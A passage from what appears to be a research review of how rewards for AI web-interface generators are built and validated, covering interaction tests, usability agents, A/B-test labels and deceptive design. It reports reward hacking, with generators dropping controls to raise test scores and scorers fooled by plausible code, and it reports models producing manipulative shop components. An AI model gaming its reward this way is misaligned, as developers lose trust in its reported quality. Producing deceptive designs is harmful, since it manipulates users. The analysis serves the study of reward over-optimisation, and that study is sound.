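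Wang and colleagues fixed this by subtracting points when a page looked clearly worse than a reference page for the same request. With references from GPT-5.5, appearance recovered to 82.3, and function, at 58.2, stayed above its starting level. When the references were the model's own earlier pages, several benchmark scores improved at first and then declined during training. The scores held up better with GPT-5.5's references.

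Those curves are the closest equivalent for interfaces to the 2022 measurements, but their scores come from automated evaluation. No published study of interface generators seems to have tracked human ratings during training. The human comparisons for ReLook and AesCoder took place after training. The CogEvol team tested two versions by hand and found 6 of 24 pages (25%) unusable before the correction and 3 of 30 (10%) after it. The prompts differed slightly, and with so few pages the difference could be due to chance.

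For such a study, a team could save the generator at eight points during training and have designers compare each version's pages with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. With 300 comparisons per version, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. At roughly 300 comparisons an hour, the study would take about eight hours of designers' time, while ReLook's training took up to 53 hours on 64 graphics processors. If the designers' preference for the newer versions began to shrink while the reward was still rising, the team would know which version to keep.

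## Scores from using the interface: interaction tests and usability agents

WebGen-R1 showed that rewards based on screenshots can leave most of a website's functions broken. A program can instead operate each generated page and base the score on what happens. Some systems run interaction tests, which check whether particular controls respond correctly. Others send a computer-use agent to explore the site and estimate how easily people could use it. However, a page that passes interaction tests can still be hard to use, and a computer-use agent can struggle with tasks that a person would find easy.

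### Combining looks, tests and code

*WebUIProof* pairs 219 detailed page descriptions with about 3,000 tests that an agent carries out in a browser. Of the descriptions, 149 are for ordinary web pages and 70 for interactive 3D simulations. The same team developed a training method, VisRL, with the reward

reward = 0.6 × appearance + 0.3 × interaction + 0.1 × code,

minus small penalties for faults such as invalid code.

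A vision-language model grades appearance from a screenshot. Half of the basic grade is for visual design and half is for visible components. A page with only one to three buttons or input fields earns at most half of the component points, and full marks require components such as tables, charts, tabs and filters. A page for paying a gas bill needs few of these, so it would lose points under this rubric for being simple. The code term adds a small bonus for features such as event handling, to discourage pages that look acceptable but do nothing.

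The interaction score comes from four steps:

1. A program finds the page's buttons, links and input fields and numbers them on a screenshot.
2. A vision-language model proposes actions, such as typing a product name and pressing "Submit".
3. The program performs the actions.
4. An action succeeds if the expected text appears or the page's elements change. It fails if an error appears or nothing visible happens.

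The score is the number of successful actions divided by the number attempted. The training tests are weaker than the benchmark's tests, which come from a description of what the page must do. The model generates the training tests from the finished page, so they are unlikely to reveal that a required function is missing.

*WebGen-Agent* (2025) had already rewarded each step of building a website with the sum of a screenshot score and a test score, though its agent tested a site only after the model rated the site's appearance satisfactory.

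### What the interaction tests added

VisRL first trained two small models, Qwen 2.5 14B and MIMO 7B, on example pages, then continued training them with either a vision reward alone or the full VisRL reward. The table shows the results for ordinary web pages. Accuracy counts a partly completed test as half and gives no credit for a page that doesn't build. The last column divides accuracy by the share of pages that built.

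| Model and training | Accuracy | Failed to build | Accuracy on pages that built |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, examples only | 26.1% | 56.3% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, vision reward | 38.8% | 41.4% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, VisRL | 41.8% | 36.1% | 65% |
| MIMO 7B, examples only | 23.8% | 58.7% | 58% |
| MIMO 7B, vision reward | 27.1% | 51.4% | 56% |
| MIMO 7B, VisRL | 33.4% | 40.2% | 56% |

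VisRL beat the vision reward with both models, almost entirely because more of its pages built successfully. Among pages that built, accuracy was practically the same. This comparison could hide some improvement in accuracy, because the extra pages that built with VisRL may have been for harder requests.

The 3D simulations don't have that problem, since all of Qwen's pages built in all three versions. Accuracy there was 32.4% after the examples, 36.5% with the vision reward and 37.4% with VisRL, so the interaction tests and code bonus together added less than one point. I expect better tests would add more, because VisRL's tests require so little of a page.

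People checked the testing agent's verdicts on 100 samples from each of three models and agreed with 82 to 86 per model. Most disagreements were about partial success. One side saw success and the other failure in one sample for Claude Sonnet 4, three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and five for the Qwen model trained with VisRL. These counts are too small to show that the trained model had learned to produce output that the agent wrongly passes, but they are worth tracking during training. Some errors occurred because the agent ran out of steps. Agreement rose from 80.0% with a limit of five steps to 86.7% with a limit of fifteen.

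### Why test-only rewards give minimal pages

The VisRL team also trained models on each part of the reward separately. With the vision score alone, pages looked good but often did not work. With the interaction score alone, the most interactions succeeded, but the pages were plain. With the code score alone, pages built reliably but were neither attractive nor very interactive.

Changing the weights had a similar effect. A weight of 0.8 on vision gave the best appearance. Moving weight to the interaction tests raised the share of pages that built successfully from about 58% to 64%, and the share on which every tested action succeeded from about 28% to 37%.

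The way VisRL calculates the interaction score probably explains the minimal pages. Suppose one page for paying a gas bill has ten controls, nine of which work, and another has only a working "Pay" button. The first page scores 0.9 and the second scores 1, although customers can't use the second to download the bill or correct their account number. Leaving out a control that might fail is easier than making it work. Writing the tests from the request before the page exists would remove this advantage, because missing functions would count as failures.

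When Wang and colleagues rewarded function, visual quality fell for a similar reason. Their models kept a few interactions that were easy to verify and simplified the rest of the page.

Wang and colleagues also changed GRPO so that working and faulty code on the same page no longer get the same advantage. When an action succeeds, the browser records which functions ran. Training then multiplies the page's advantage, for each piece of code, by

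weight = 1 + β × (sign of the advantage) × γ^depth,

before a rescaling that keeps the average unchanged. Depth is 0 for the function that did the work, 1 for the function that called it, and so on. Code that did not run has a weight of 1. The constants β and γ lie between 0 and 1.

If both are 0.5 and the page is better than average, the function that records a payment has a weight of 1.5 and the function that called it has 1.25. If the page is worse than average, the weights are 0.5 and 0.75, so training discourages the working parts less than the rest. Wang and colleagues use only successful actions because a failed action may be due to code that the model never wrote, which can't be traced.

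The complete method raised Qwen3.6-35B's accuracy on WebGen-Bench from 48.8% to 56.9%. Most of the training requests were for games, so the gain on ordinary websites suggests that the model learned general skills for making pages respond to users.

### When something changes but the function fails

VisRL can count an action as successful because the page changed. *WebVibe* points out that a page change does not prove the intended logic ran. For example, clicking a filter button might highlight the button without filtering the list.

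WebVibe's tests check for specific results. In one example, searching a list of eight entries for "teacher" should leave only the three correct ones. For links between pages, the browser's Back button must also return to the previous page. A page that doesn't render gets no reward.

Stricter tests can reject pages that work. In the search example, the generated page failed because the program could not find its search field by the expected label. A person might have found the field by its position or icon. If so, the page was usable, and training would push the model towards using the expected label rather than repairing a broken search. This may still help blind users, who rely on labels.

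### Looking right and working

In *UI2App*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far appearance and function can diverge. They gave six models sets of screenshots from 95 open-source web applications and asked for working copies, without explaining how anything should behave. The visual score compares the size, text, position and colour of the blocks on each page with those in the original. The interaction score measures whether the functions implied by the screenshots work, giving more weight to those that are harder to build. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

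| Model | Visual score | Interaction score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2 | 8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.3 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 58.5 | 15.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 33.2 | 4.6 |

Gemini's copies looked most like the originals, but its interaction score was less than a quarter of Claude's. In one online shop, the tester added an item to the cart twice and then opened the cart page. Claude's version updated the counter and carried the items over to the cart page, while Gemini's did neither. Functions like the cart, whose effects must last from one page to the next, were hard for every model. Claude scored 15.8 on them, and the other five scored 3.5 or less.

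The rank correlation between the two columns is weak (0.31), and six models are too few to distinguish it from zero. It may also overstate the link, because an application that fails to run gets zero on both scores. Among applications that ran, the models' average visual scores differed by at most 11.8 points, so appearance gave little indication of which model's applications worked.

These results give reason for caution about visual rewards, but they don't directly measure how such a reward would perform. The visual score measures similarity to an original, not attractiveness. The study also compares different models, whereas a reward would be used to compare pages from the same model.

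Chen and colleagues automated the interaction score with GPT-6 Luna, which read each application's code and screenshots without running it. On 45 applications that people had also tested by hand, it agreed with them on 81.8% of outcomes for individual types of function. Its average scores for the six models correlated with the human ones at 0.991. Errors largely cancel out when scores are averaged over a whole benchmark, but a reward is computed for one page at a time, and nearly one outcome in five would be wrong. Because the scorer doesn't run the application, a generator could also learn to write code that looks functional but doesn't work.

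### Correcting a judge with database outcomes

A more direct test is whether the user got what they asked for. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes GENUI-Harness, a system in which a model writes a small interface for a single request, such as changing a flight. The user makes their choices in the interface, and an agent then updates the booking database. The attempt succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as the user's request requires.

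Running this process for every page during training would take too much compute, so the team used a language model as a judge. It compared each page's code and a text listing of its controls with those of an interface that had worked. The judge could give high scores to forms that looked plausible but failed in use.

A component named Reward Auditor looks for such errors. It runs the full process on a sample of pages and compares the database outcome with the reward, treating a reward of at least 0.5 as a prediction of success. Claude Opus 5 then examines the failures that scored well and the successes that scored badly, and revises the judge's rubric and the scoring rules. Before accepting a revision, it applies the new rules to the same stored pages, so any change in scores must come from the rules.

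After two rounds, the reward was as follows.

| Result | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| No code found | 0 |
| Wrong format | 0.02 |
| Incomplete code | 0.05 |
| Code uses an icon that doesn't exist | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Page does not render | 0.10 |
| Page renders but is nearly empty | 0.15 |
| Anything better | 0.20 + 0.80 × quality × accessibility |

Quality is the judge's grade from 0 to 1. Accessibility starts at 1 and falls to as low as 0.5 if controls have missing or unsuitable labels. A page with a quality of 0.8 and no labelling faults scores 0.84 overall.

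The small rewards for failed pages differ, so the model can learn from them with GRPO. A page that renders but is nearly empty now scores higher than one that doesn't render. Under the original reward, eight pages that all failed would all get zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

The team applied this to a model with 4 billion parameters. Its average success rate was 3.22% before training, 27.67% after learning from examples and 36.00% after reinforcement learning with the final reward. Most of the gain came from the examples, but reinforcement learning worked better with the final reward than with the original or the first-round version.

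Part of the audit used 1,618 pages that a model wrote while training against the original reward, which is useful because these pages are more likely to contain the tricks that training encourages.

A screenshot judge could easily miss the remaining failures, because the forms could still look fine. One form let the user select only one hotel when they wanted two. Another fixed the cabin class at "Economy" for someone who wanted "Premium Economy".

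Checking database outcomes also offers some protection against a bias towards engagement. If a form added travel insurance the user had not requested, and the simulated user left it selected, the database would not match the request.

The "user" in these tests is a language model that can read the page's source code and knows the intended result, so it may cope with a form that would confuse a person. The text listing of controls also does not show whether they overlap on the screen. An exact match shows that the interface allowed the right result, but gives little information about how much effort a person would have needed.

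### Training an agent to judge usability

Gao and colleagues tried to measure usability more directly. They had a coding agent build working copies of 137 popular websites, with up to eight versions of each, and 879 sites remained after quality checks. The agent then added usability defects to some of these, which produced another 1,707 sites, for a total of 2,586.

Each defect violated one of eight design principles. Three of the researchers checked 47 sites without knowing which had defects. In 75% of cases, all three judged the defective version less usable, so most of the labels seem sound, but a fair number are debatable.

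The team also collected the 510 comparisons by people with a design background, who saw two versions of the same site, neither with deliberate defects. Where several people judged the same pair, agreement was low (alpha = 0.308). This is not surprising, because the same model had written both versions from the same prompt.

To assess a site, a computer-use agent lists the site's most important goals, tries at least three ways of using it, and stops after at most 50 actions. It then reviews its notes and scores from 0 to 100 how likely it is that an average user could complete the most important tasks.

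Training such an agent requires target scores, and nobody knows the true usability of these sites. Giving every original site a target of 100 would be wrong, because the originals have faults of their own. Gao and colleagues instead required a minimum difference, or margin, between the original and the defective version. The agent tests each site up to 24 times. If the mean scores are μₚ for the original and μ_d for the defective version, and their difference is smaller than the margin m, the targets are

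original: (μₚ + μ_d)/2 + m/2

defective: (μₚ + μ_d)/2 − m/2.

If the agent's mean scores are 70 for the original and 66 for the defective version, and the margin is 10, the targets are 73 and 63, each 5 points from the midpoint of 68. If the agent had wrongly given the original 66 and the defective version 70, the targets would still be 73 for the original and 63 for the defective version, which would reverse the agent's ranking. If the means were 80 and 66, the difference would already exceed the margin, so the means themselves would be the targets. The actual margins were 12 or 15, depending on the model.

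For each site, the team selected the session whose score was closest to the target and trained the agent to reproduce it, including its actions and reasoning. This keeps the agent's general level of scoring but teaches it to separate better sites from worse ones. The training improved the score's accuracy by an average of 22.6% over the untrained models, compared with 8.0% when the targets were 100 and 0.

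### How well the scores match the labels

Gao and colleagues report accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, so their AUC figures are not directly comparable with those for tappability or gaze. Their best agent reached 0.632 on sites with injected defects and 0.607 on designers' preferences.

The untrained models scored near chance, and some scored below it. Before training, the best agent scored about 0.38 on the defects, which the team describes as below chance, so chance is presumably about 0.5. Training clearly helped, but an AUC of 0.632 still leaves many errors. The result on designers' preferences is hard to improve much because designers agree so little with one another.

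The researchers also checked whether the agent's criticisms were true. They gave 1 point for a real problem, 0.5 for something that had happened to the agent but would not trouble a person, and 0 for an invented problem. Training raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.62 on the synthetic sites, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 on the corresponding real sites.

These averages come from ten synthetic sites and ten real ones, so the small gain on real sites could be due to chance. Its small size suggests the agent learned mainly to recognise the kinds of fault the coding agent introduced, much as UIClip learned to recognise the damage from its scripts. A generator that produces sites like the training examples would get more reliable scores than one whose sites resemble polished commercial products.

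### Working, usable and easy for an agent

Interaction tests and usability scores can rank pages differently for good reasons. Suppose a gas company's payment page passes every test but is hard to use because customers have to remember a twelve-digit account number from the previous screen. Another page might be very easy to use except for a "Print" link that does nothing. The first page would score higher on the interaction tests, but most customers would probably prefer the second.

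The usability agent could also miss the problem with the account number, because it keeps its last five screenshots and a written record of the session and so can easily recall the number. It can also struggle with things that people find easy. Each action takes about five seconds, and the delay sometimes makes the agent miss a target and report a usability fault. On real sites, it also treated login checks as faults because it had no account.

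| | Easy for the agent | Hard for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for people | No problem | False alarm, such as a login check |
| Hard for people | Missed problem, such as a number to remember | Useful warning |

Only the lower-right cell gives a developer the right reason to lower a score. Training a generator on the agent's score would push it to avoid the whole right-hand column, but not to fix the problems in the lower-left cell.

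An agent's trace, the record of its screenshots, actions and reasoning, can help distinguish these cases. On the classified-ads site Craigslist, the agent opened an advertisement for a phone and then tried to return to the search results by clicking "prev", which led to a different advertisement. The correct control was an upward arrow between "prev" and "next". The agent concluded that the navigation was unreliable and gave the site a score of 65.

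The trace supports the narrower criticism that the arrow is easy to overlook. A person might well make the same mistake, though many would use the browser's Back button. Without the trace, a developer would see only the score of 65 and might change the wrong thing. Watching a few people try to return to the results would show whether the arrow is a problem for them too.

Traces can also be too poor to use. The team collected about 27,000 sessions per model, but only about 4,000 passed a filter for length, variety of screens and clicks that had an effect. The filter was meant to remove sessions where the agent got stuck. It may also have removed sessions on sites with unresponsive buttons, because in both cases the agent clicks and nothing changes.

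The scoring instructions also confuse whether an interface works with whether it is usable. They tell the agent to watch for failed page loads, unresponsive clicks and unfinished tasks, and to treat repeated notes about waiting as a warning. These are mostly signs of broken software, and some could come from the agent's own delays. The score does not separately measure time or satisfaction, the other parts of ISO's definition.

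### Using the agent's score as a reward

Gao and colleagues propose using their scores to rank generated interfaces and to train the models that produce them. They did not train a model this way, so the effects of such training remain unknown.

Training on these scores would take a lot of agent time. A session of 50 actions takes about four minutes, so comparing two sites takes more than eight. The designers needed about 55 seconds per pair, though a developer can run many copies of the agent at once. With 16 sites per request and 400 training steps, as in WebGen-R1, even one request per step would require 6,400 sessions, or about 440 hours of agent time. Averaging several sessions per site to reduce noise would multiply this.

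Over-optimisation against the agent's score would likely take two forms. Because the agent chooses which tasks to test after seeing the site, a generator could raise its score by offering fewer functions, as with VisRL's interaction tests. The generator could also learn to suit the agent, for example by replacing a calendar that people like with a text field that the agent handles more reliably. Fixing the tasks in advance would prevent the first problem. Detecting the second would require people to attempt the same tasks on the same sites, but the team compared the agent only with designers' preferences and injected defects.

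The labels have no obvious bias towards engagement, since neither the defects nor the designers' choices involved sales or time spent. But the agent's list of important goals determines what it tests. On a subscription site, it might test signing up and never try to cancel. Even if it did try, deceptive design can mislead agents as well as people.

For now, the score seems better suited to choosing among a few finished candidates than to guiding a long training run. A developer could use tests written from the request to discard sites that don't work, have the agent examine the rest several times, and read its traces before asking people to try the best two or three.

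## A/B-test winners as training labels

An A/B test records what real visitors did, often with their own money at stake, whereas the designers who compared websites for Gao and colleagues had nothing to buy or book on those sites. Companies run many A/B tests, and past results could supply preference pairs for training a generator. However, which version is labeled the winner depends on the metric the company chose, and many published results are too noisy to trust.

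### Three hundred published winners

Jeon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) introduced WiserUI-Bench in *G-FOCUS*. The benchmark has 300 pairs of real interfaces (252 for the web, 48 for phones), each with an A/B-test winner. It measures what they call "persuasiveness", or how well an interface leads people to do what its owner wants. The pairs come from VWO, Mobbin and GoodUI, three websites that publish or analyse tests. Online shops account for a large share because they test often to increase sales.

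The team removed arrows and circles that pointed out the changes. GPT-4o then sorted the pairs by page type and industry and used the accompanying text to draft reasons for each win. Three design professionals checked and refined these reasons.

The tests used different metrics to pick winners. Jeon and colleagues mention conversion rates "or other desired user behaviors". A conversion rate is the share of visitors who take a desired action, such as buying or registering. Their example record lists the page type, the industry, the differences between the versions and the supposed benefit of each difference, but not the metric. A model trained on such records can't distinguish a version that won on clicks from one that won on purchases.

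GoodUI's *Discover UI Design Decisions Of Leading Companies*, an even less direct source, infers test results from which version a company kept. Etsy tested a high-contrast search button, and a few months later the button seemed to be live, so GoodUI treats it as the winner. Walmart dropped a navigation redesign with at least eight changes, and GoodUI suspects that good and bad changes cancelled out. But companies can also keep or drop a version because of cost or branding. If WiserUI-Bench took pairs from this collection, some of its labels record a business decision rather than a measured difference in behaviour.

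### Why the order of the screenshots matters

Vision-language models often favour an image because of its position. Jeon and colleagues therefore ask about every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Their main measure, consistent accuracy, is the share of pairs a model gets right both times. Their prompting method, also named G-FOCUS, has the model infer the page's goal, list the differences, argue for each version and then weigh the arguments. They report that it was more consistent and accurate than other prompting methods.

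Bougie and colleagues also give results for newer models. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how often a model was right when it chose the same version both times.

| Model | Right, winner shown first | Right, winner shown second | Right both times | Right when consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| o1 | 16.6% | 97.8% | 15.6% | 93% |
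| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 88.3% | 30.1% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 84.6% | 26.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 89.8% | 31.1% | 81% |
| GPT-5, with a debate between copies | 53.8% | 69.6% | 40.6% | 70% |

OpenAI's o1 picked the second image almost every time. This bias is hard to see in its average accuracy over both orders, which is 57%, because a model that always picked the second image would still score 50%. Such a model's consistent accuracy would be zero, since it would get each pair right in only one order.

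However, consistent accuracy understates how useful these models could be for labelling. The share of pairs a model gets wrong both times is

100% − (right, winner first) − (right, winner second) + (right both times).

GPT-5 gave the same answer twice on 38.5% of the pairs, and 81% of those answers were right. On 7.4% of all pairs, it gave the same wrong answer twice. Jeon and colleagues propose using such judgements as preference labels for interface generators. A developer who kept only the consistent answers would discard more than 60% of the pairs, but a generator can always produce more.

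The 81% may be optimistic for new pages. The consistent pairs are probably the easier ones, and since the tests were already public, a model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

### PerceptUI: learning to explain the choice

PerceptUI, the model by Bougie and colleagues, starts from an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. For each training example, GPT-5.5 receives the answer that people gave and writes a short explanation covering the visible evidence, any relevant facts about the person, and why the other answers fit less well. PerceptUI learns to produce the explanation and then the answer. In a second stage, PerceptUI's parameters stay fixed while GPT-5.5 analyzes PerceptUI's mistakes on separate examples and rewrites the prompt.

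Bougie and colleagues used a survey of about 500 participants on car displays to compare this method with simpler kinds of training. Training on the answers alone gave 56.7% accuracy, and adding explanations of only the chosen answer gave 58.0%. Explaining why the alternatives fit less well raised accuracy to 60.4%, and rewriting the prompt raised it to 62.2%.

On WiserUI-Bench, PerceptUI picked the winner in 62.1% of pairs when it was shown first and 86.4% when it was shown second. The average of 74.3% is well above GPT-5's 61.9%. Bougie and colleagues also report a consistent accuracy, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, of 44.3%. This can't be correct if the accuracies for the two orders are. The model would have been wrong on 37.9% of pairs in one order and 13.6% in the other, so at most 51.5% of pairs could include an error and at least 48.5% must have been right in both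 orders.

Either figure would be the best in the table, but the scores aren't directly comparable because several of the other models were scored on all 300 pairs, while PerceptUI was trained on some of the pairs and tested on the rest. If it was tested on 60 pairs, its score would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

The results on people's opinions are broader. Besides the first-impression ratings and designers' choices covered earlier, Bougie and colleagues tested PerceptUI on ratings of websites' trustworthiness, expected usability and similar qualities. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.70 with the rater's profile and 0.57 with a generic one, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5. WiserUI-Bench has no visitor profiles, so PerceptUI can't benefit from them there.

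One weakness of using the explanations as training data for A/B results is that GPT-5.5 must justify whichever version won, even if it won by chance or because a box was ticked by default. It will probably write something plausible about clarity or ease of use. The professionals behind WiserUI-Bench also knew which versions had won and used usability heuristics to explain why. PerceptUI recovered 69% of their reasons and GPT-5 recovered 54%, but these figures only measure agreement with the professionals. Nobody ran a further experiment to test whether those reasons caused the wins.

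### When the winner won by chance

A published A/B test reported that rounding the corners of buttons increased clicks by 55%. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) describes much larger tests that found little or no effect. It attributes such exaggerated results to the winner's curse. When a test has too few visitors, a small real effect can reach statistical significance only if chance makes it look much larger.

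Suppose 3% of a shop's visitors buy something, and a new page truly raises sales by 2%, to 3.06%. A test with 10,000 visitors per version would produce about 300 buyers for the old page and 306 for the new one, but chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 24 buyers. The better page would come out ahead only 60% of the time. To reach significance, one page needs a lead of about 47 buyers, or 16%, which is eight times the true effect. The worse page would win in about a quarter of the significant results.

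To have an 80% chance of a significant result from this 2% improvement, the shop would need about 1.3 million visitors per version. Few of the published tests seem to be close to this size. In a plan for replicating common design changes, Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2025) list five GoodUI tests that removed the coupon-code field on a payment page or made it less prominent. Each test had between 2,000 and 16,000 visits, and only one had a p-value below 0.05.

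*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight replications of four such changes, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. Earlier reports had greatly exaggerated the effects. Even these tests were too small to measure purchases or revenue per user in a practical amount of time, so the team used click-through rates and items added to the cart instead. Clicks are far more common than purchases, so they give reliable results sooner. Developers who want labels with little noise therefore have a statistical reason to prefer metrics that are further from what customers want.

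Screenshots also don't show some changes that have strong effects. Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer describe opening links in a new browser tab as one of the most successful changes they have seen. It raised clicks per user by 8.9% on MSN's UK home page and bookings by 3% to 4% on Airbnb. They also cite a test in which slowing pages by a tenth of a second reduced revenue by 0.6%. A predictor trained on screenshots of such tests would either link the result to something else on the page or fail to explain it.

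### How the choice of metric becomes the label

More visitors would remove the noise but not the bias towards engagement. The label records which version produced more of the action the company was counting, so even a perfect predictor would reproduce the company's choice of metric. The coupon field is a mild example. In one experiment that Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer cite, making the field less prominent brought a 2.8% gain and removing it brought 7.8%. Removal is therefore labelled the better design for all customers, though those without a code may be glad not to go looking for one and those with a code lose the discount.

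In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American adults a paid identity-theft protection service that participants believed was real, and randomly assigned them to different designs. The control version simply let people accept or decline. The mild version preselected and recommended the "accept" option and required extra steps to decline. The aggressive version added more screens, mandatory waits and a confusingly worded question.

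| Design | Accepted the service | Result against the control on acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 11.3% | – |
| Mild deceptive design | 25.8% | Wins |
| Aggressive deceptive design | 41.9% | Wins |

The aggressive version also beats the mild one, so every possible preference pair labels the more deceptive design as better. If a generator produced these three designs, a perfect predictor of acceptance would rank the aggressive version first every time. The price of the service affected acceptance much less than the design did.

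If the control shows how many people want the service when asked plainly, the design produced more than half of the acceptances in the mild version (14.5 of 25.8 percentage points) and nearly three quarters in the aggressive version.

These effects are so large that a test needs only about 110 people per version to detect the mild design's effect reliably, compared with 1.3 million for the 2% improvement in the shop. If companies try both honest and deceptive changes, a dataset built from small published tests will therefore miss most of the honest improvements but include the deceptive ones. Filtering for statistical significance would make the labels more accurate but could increase the share of deceptive winners. No one seems to have measured how many of WiserUI-Bench's winners are deceptive. The effects may also be smaller on live websites than for a one-off offer in a study.

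A predictor trained on single screenshots could learn to favour preselected options, and one trained on full recordings could also learn to favour forced waits and extra screens. Bougie and colleagues warn that developers could use predictions of user responses to optimise interfaces for persuasion or manipulation.

### The case for using behaviour

Conversion can also rise for reasons that are good for users. Jeon and colleagues note that removing one field from a registration form can raise registrations because the form takes less effort. Here the company and its customers want the same thing, and the winning version is more efficient in ISO's sense. *Introduction and Motivation*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes an experiment in which revenue rose dramatically while measures of user experience did not significantly worsen.

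Behaviour is also harder to fake than opinion. A rater can call a payment page easy to use without trying it, but a visitor has to find the button and enter the right details, and usually doesn't know that anyone is comparing versions. I think this is a strong argument for collecting behavioural labels, especially for pages where people arrive knowing what they want, such as a page for paying a gas bill. If more people complete the payment, the page has almost certainly improved.

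The argument is weaker when a site offers visitors something they didn't come for. The acceptances in the identity-theft experiment were real, but many people accepted something they would have declined if asked plainly. Even an accurate record of behaviour doesn't show whether visitors understood or wanted the result.

### Measurements that separate clarity from pressure

A company could find out by following up with a sample of visitors. Suppose a gas company offers boiler insurance for a monthly fee, and tests its original page against two others, one that states the price more clearly and one with the insurance already selected. The numbers below are invented.

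| Per 1,000 visitors | Original | Clearer price | Preselected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed up | 50 | 65 | 110 |
| Signed up and know the monthly fee | 45 | 62 | 50 |
| Also still want the insurance after a month | 40 | 56 | 42 |

The preselected version wins on sign-ups by a wide margin. In the last row, the clearer page wins and the preselected version is barely better than the original.

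Comprehension is the most direct of these measures. Just after people sign up, the company can ask them what they agreed to and what it costs. It should also ask some of those who declined, because a confusing page can lead people to turn down insurance they wanted.

Regret takes longer to measure. The company could ask people after a month whether they would make the same choice again. Cancellations within the first few weeks are similar evidence and don't require a survey, but only if cancelling is easy. Amazon's cancellation process would have made a poor sign-up page look better by this measure, because fewer of the people who regretted joining would have managed to cancel.

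Complaints and refund requests take effort, so each one is fairly strong evidence of a problem, but most dissatisfied customers never send one. Relying on these signals would also miss some deceptive designs. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that the aggressive version of a deceptive design provoked a backlash, while the mild version more than doubled acceptance without one. A company that watched only complaints or satisfaction scores could therefore conclude that the mild version was harmless.

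A developer could use these measurements to change the labels themselves, marking a version as better only if it raised conversion without lowering comprehension or increasing regret, and leaving out pairs where the measures disagree. This would require far fewer comparisons than tests of small changes in sales, because the deceptive designs that most need excluding tend to have large effects. But companies would have to collect and share data that past A/B tests seldom include.

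### Learning satisfaction from clicks and cursor movements

*Ensuring Web Interface Quality through Usability-Based Split Testing* (Speicher, Both and Gaedke, 2014) proposes comparing versions of a page by usability instead of conversion. Surveying every visitor is impractical, so the paper's tool, WaPPU, learns from questionnaire answers and recorded interactions, such as cursor movements and clicks, to predict usability from interactions alone. In a test on a real search engine, WaPPU detected even subtle differences between versions, and its predictions were of reasonable quality.

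The labels are opinions again, but people formed them while using the page for a purpose of their own. This should make them less dependent on appearance than ratings of screenshots, although the cash-machine study suggests that looks can still influence usability ratings after use. The main obstacle to using such a model as a reward is that a newly generated page has no clicks or cursor movements until people use it. A company could use the model to choose between a few live versions, but not to score thousands of pages during training.

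Adaptive interfaces avoid this problem because they change while people are using them. *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) describes one that can rearrange its layout, change the text size and colours, show more or less information, and switch between menu types. An earlier version used reinforcement learning to maximise user engagement. It was trained and tested entirely in simulation, so the results show that it could raise predicted engagement, but not that people liked the changes.

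The team then added human feedback. In a first study, the experimenter gave all the feedback, and the improvement in participants' satisfaction and engagement was not statistically significant. In the 2025 study, each of 33 participants gave feedback on examples of possible adaptations. A separate model of each person's preferences then adjusted the reward, which still included the original models' predictions.

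Participants used a course website and a trip planner, and had a significantly better experience with the adaptive versions than with the fixed ones. The researchers measured satisfaction with a questionnaire on qualities such as ease of use and consistency. Their measure of engagement included appearance and a sense of control, so it reflects users' opinions more than their clicks or time spent.

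The result is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Participants who had trained their own interface may have expected to like it, and adaptation might have helped even without their feedback. A third version that adapted using only the original engagement reward would have shown whether the feedback led to different changes and whether participants preferred the resulting interface.

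## Deceptive design in generated interfaces

General-purpose language models produce deceptive designs even when someone asks only for an ordinary part of an online shop, so a generator can learn deceptive design without A/B-test winners.

### An audit of 1,080 shop components

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, asked four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) for 15 common shop components, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a form for cancelling a membership. The models wrote the components without JavaScript. The baseline prompt did not mention anyone's interests. A second version added nine business rules, such as maximising sales, time on site and clicks on advertisements. A third added seven rules for the user's benefit, such as clear feedback and efficient tasks. Six repetitions of every combination gave 1,080 components.

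Each model also had to explain its choice of colours and layout, what would make the component appear, and what people could do with it. Annotators with a background in interaction design then used the code and these explanations to label deceptive designs, following a published classification with five strategies.

| Strategy | Instances | Example from the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface interference | 671 | A colour chosen to create urgency |
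| Forced action | 167 | A registration window that nobody can dismiss |
| Social engineering | 149 | A warning about the benefits a cancelling member will lose |
| Sneaking | 37 | A high rating without the number of reviews |
| Obstruction | 37 | A cart with no way to remove an item |

The annotators disagreed a good deal at first, but Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.82 after they refined the definitions. A label counted only if at least two annotators chose it. Of the components, 603 (55.8%) contained at least one deceptive design and 330 (30.6%) contained two or more. The share with at least one ranged from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini. All 72 banners advertising deals had at least one, compared with 5.6% of search panels.

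The headline figure depends on a broad definition of deceptive design. It includes 226 instances of colours meant to influence emotions, but a model that has to justify a red button may produce a marketing reason after choosing the colour. Another 114 instances concern missing information, often a privacy notice, which a complete website might provide elsewhere on the page. Excluding these 340 instances would still leave at least 263 components (24%) with a deceptive design, which is a more cautious estimate but still a high one.

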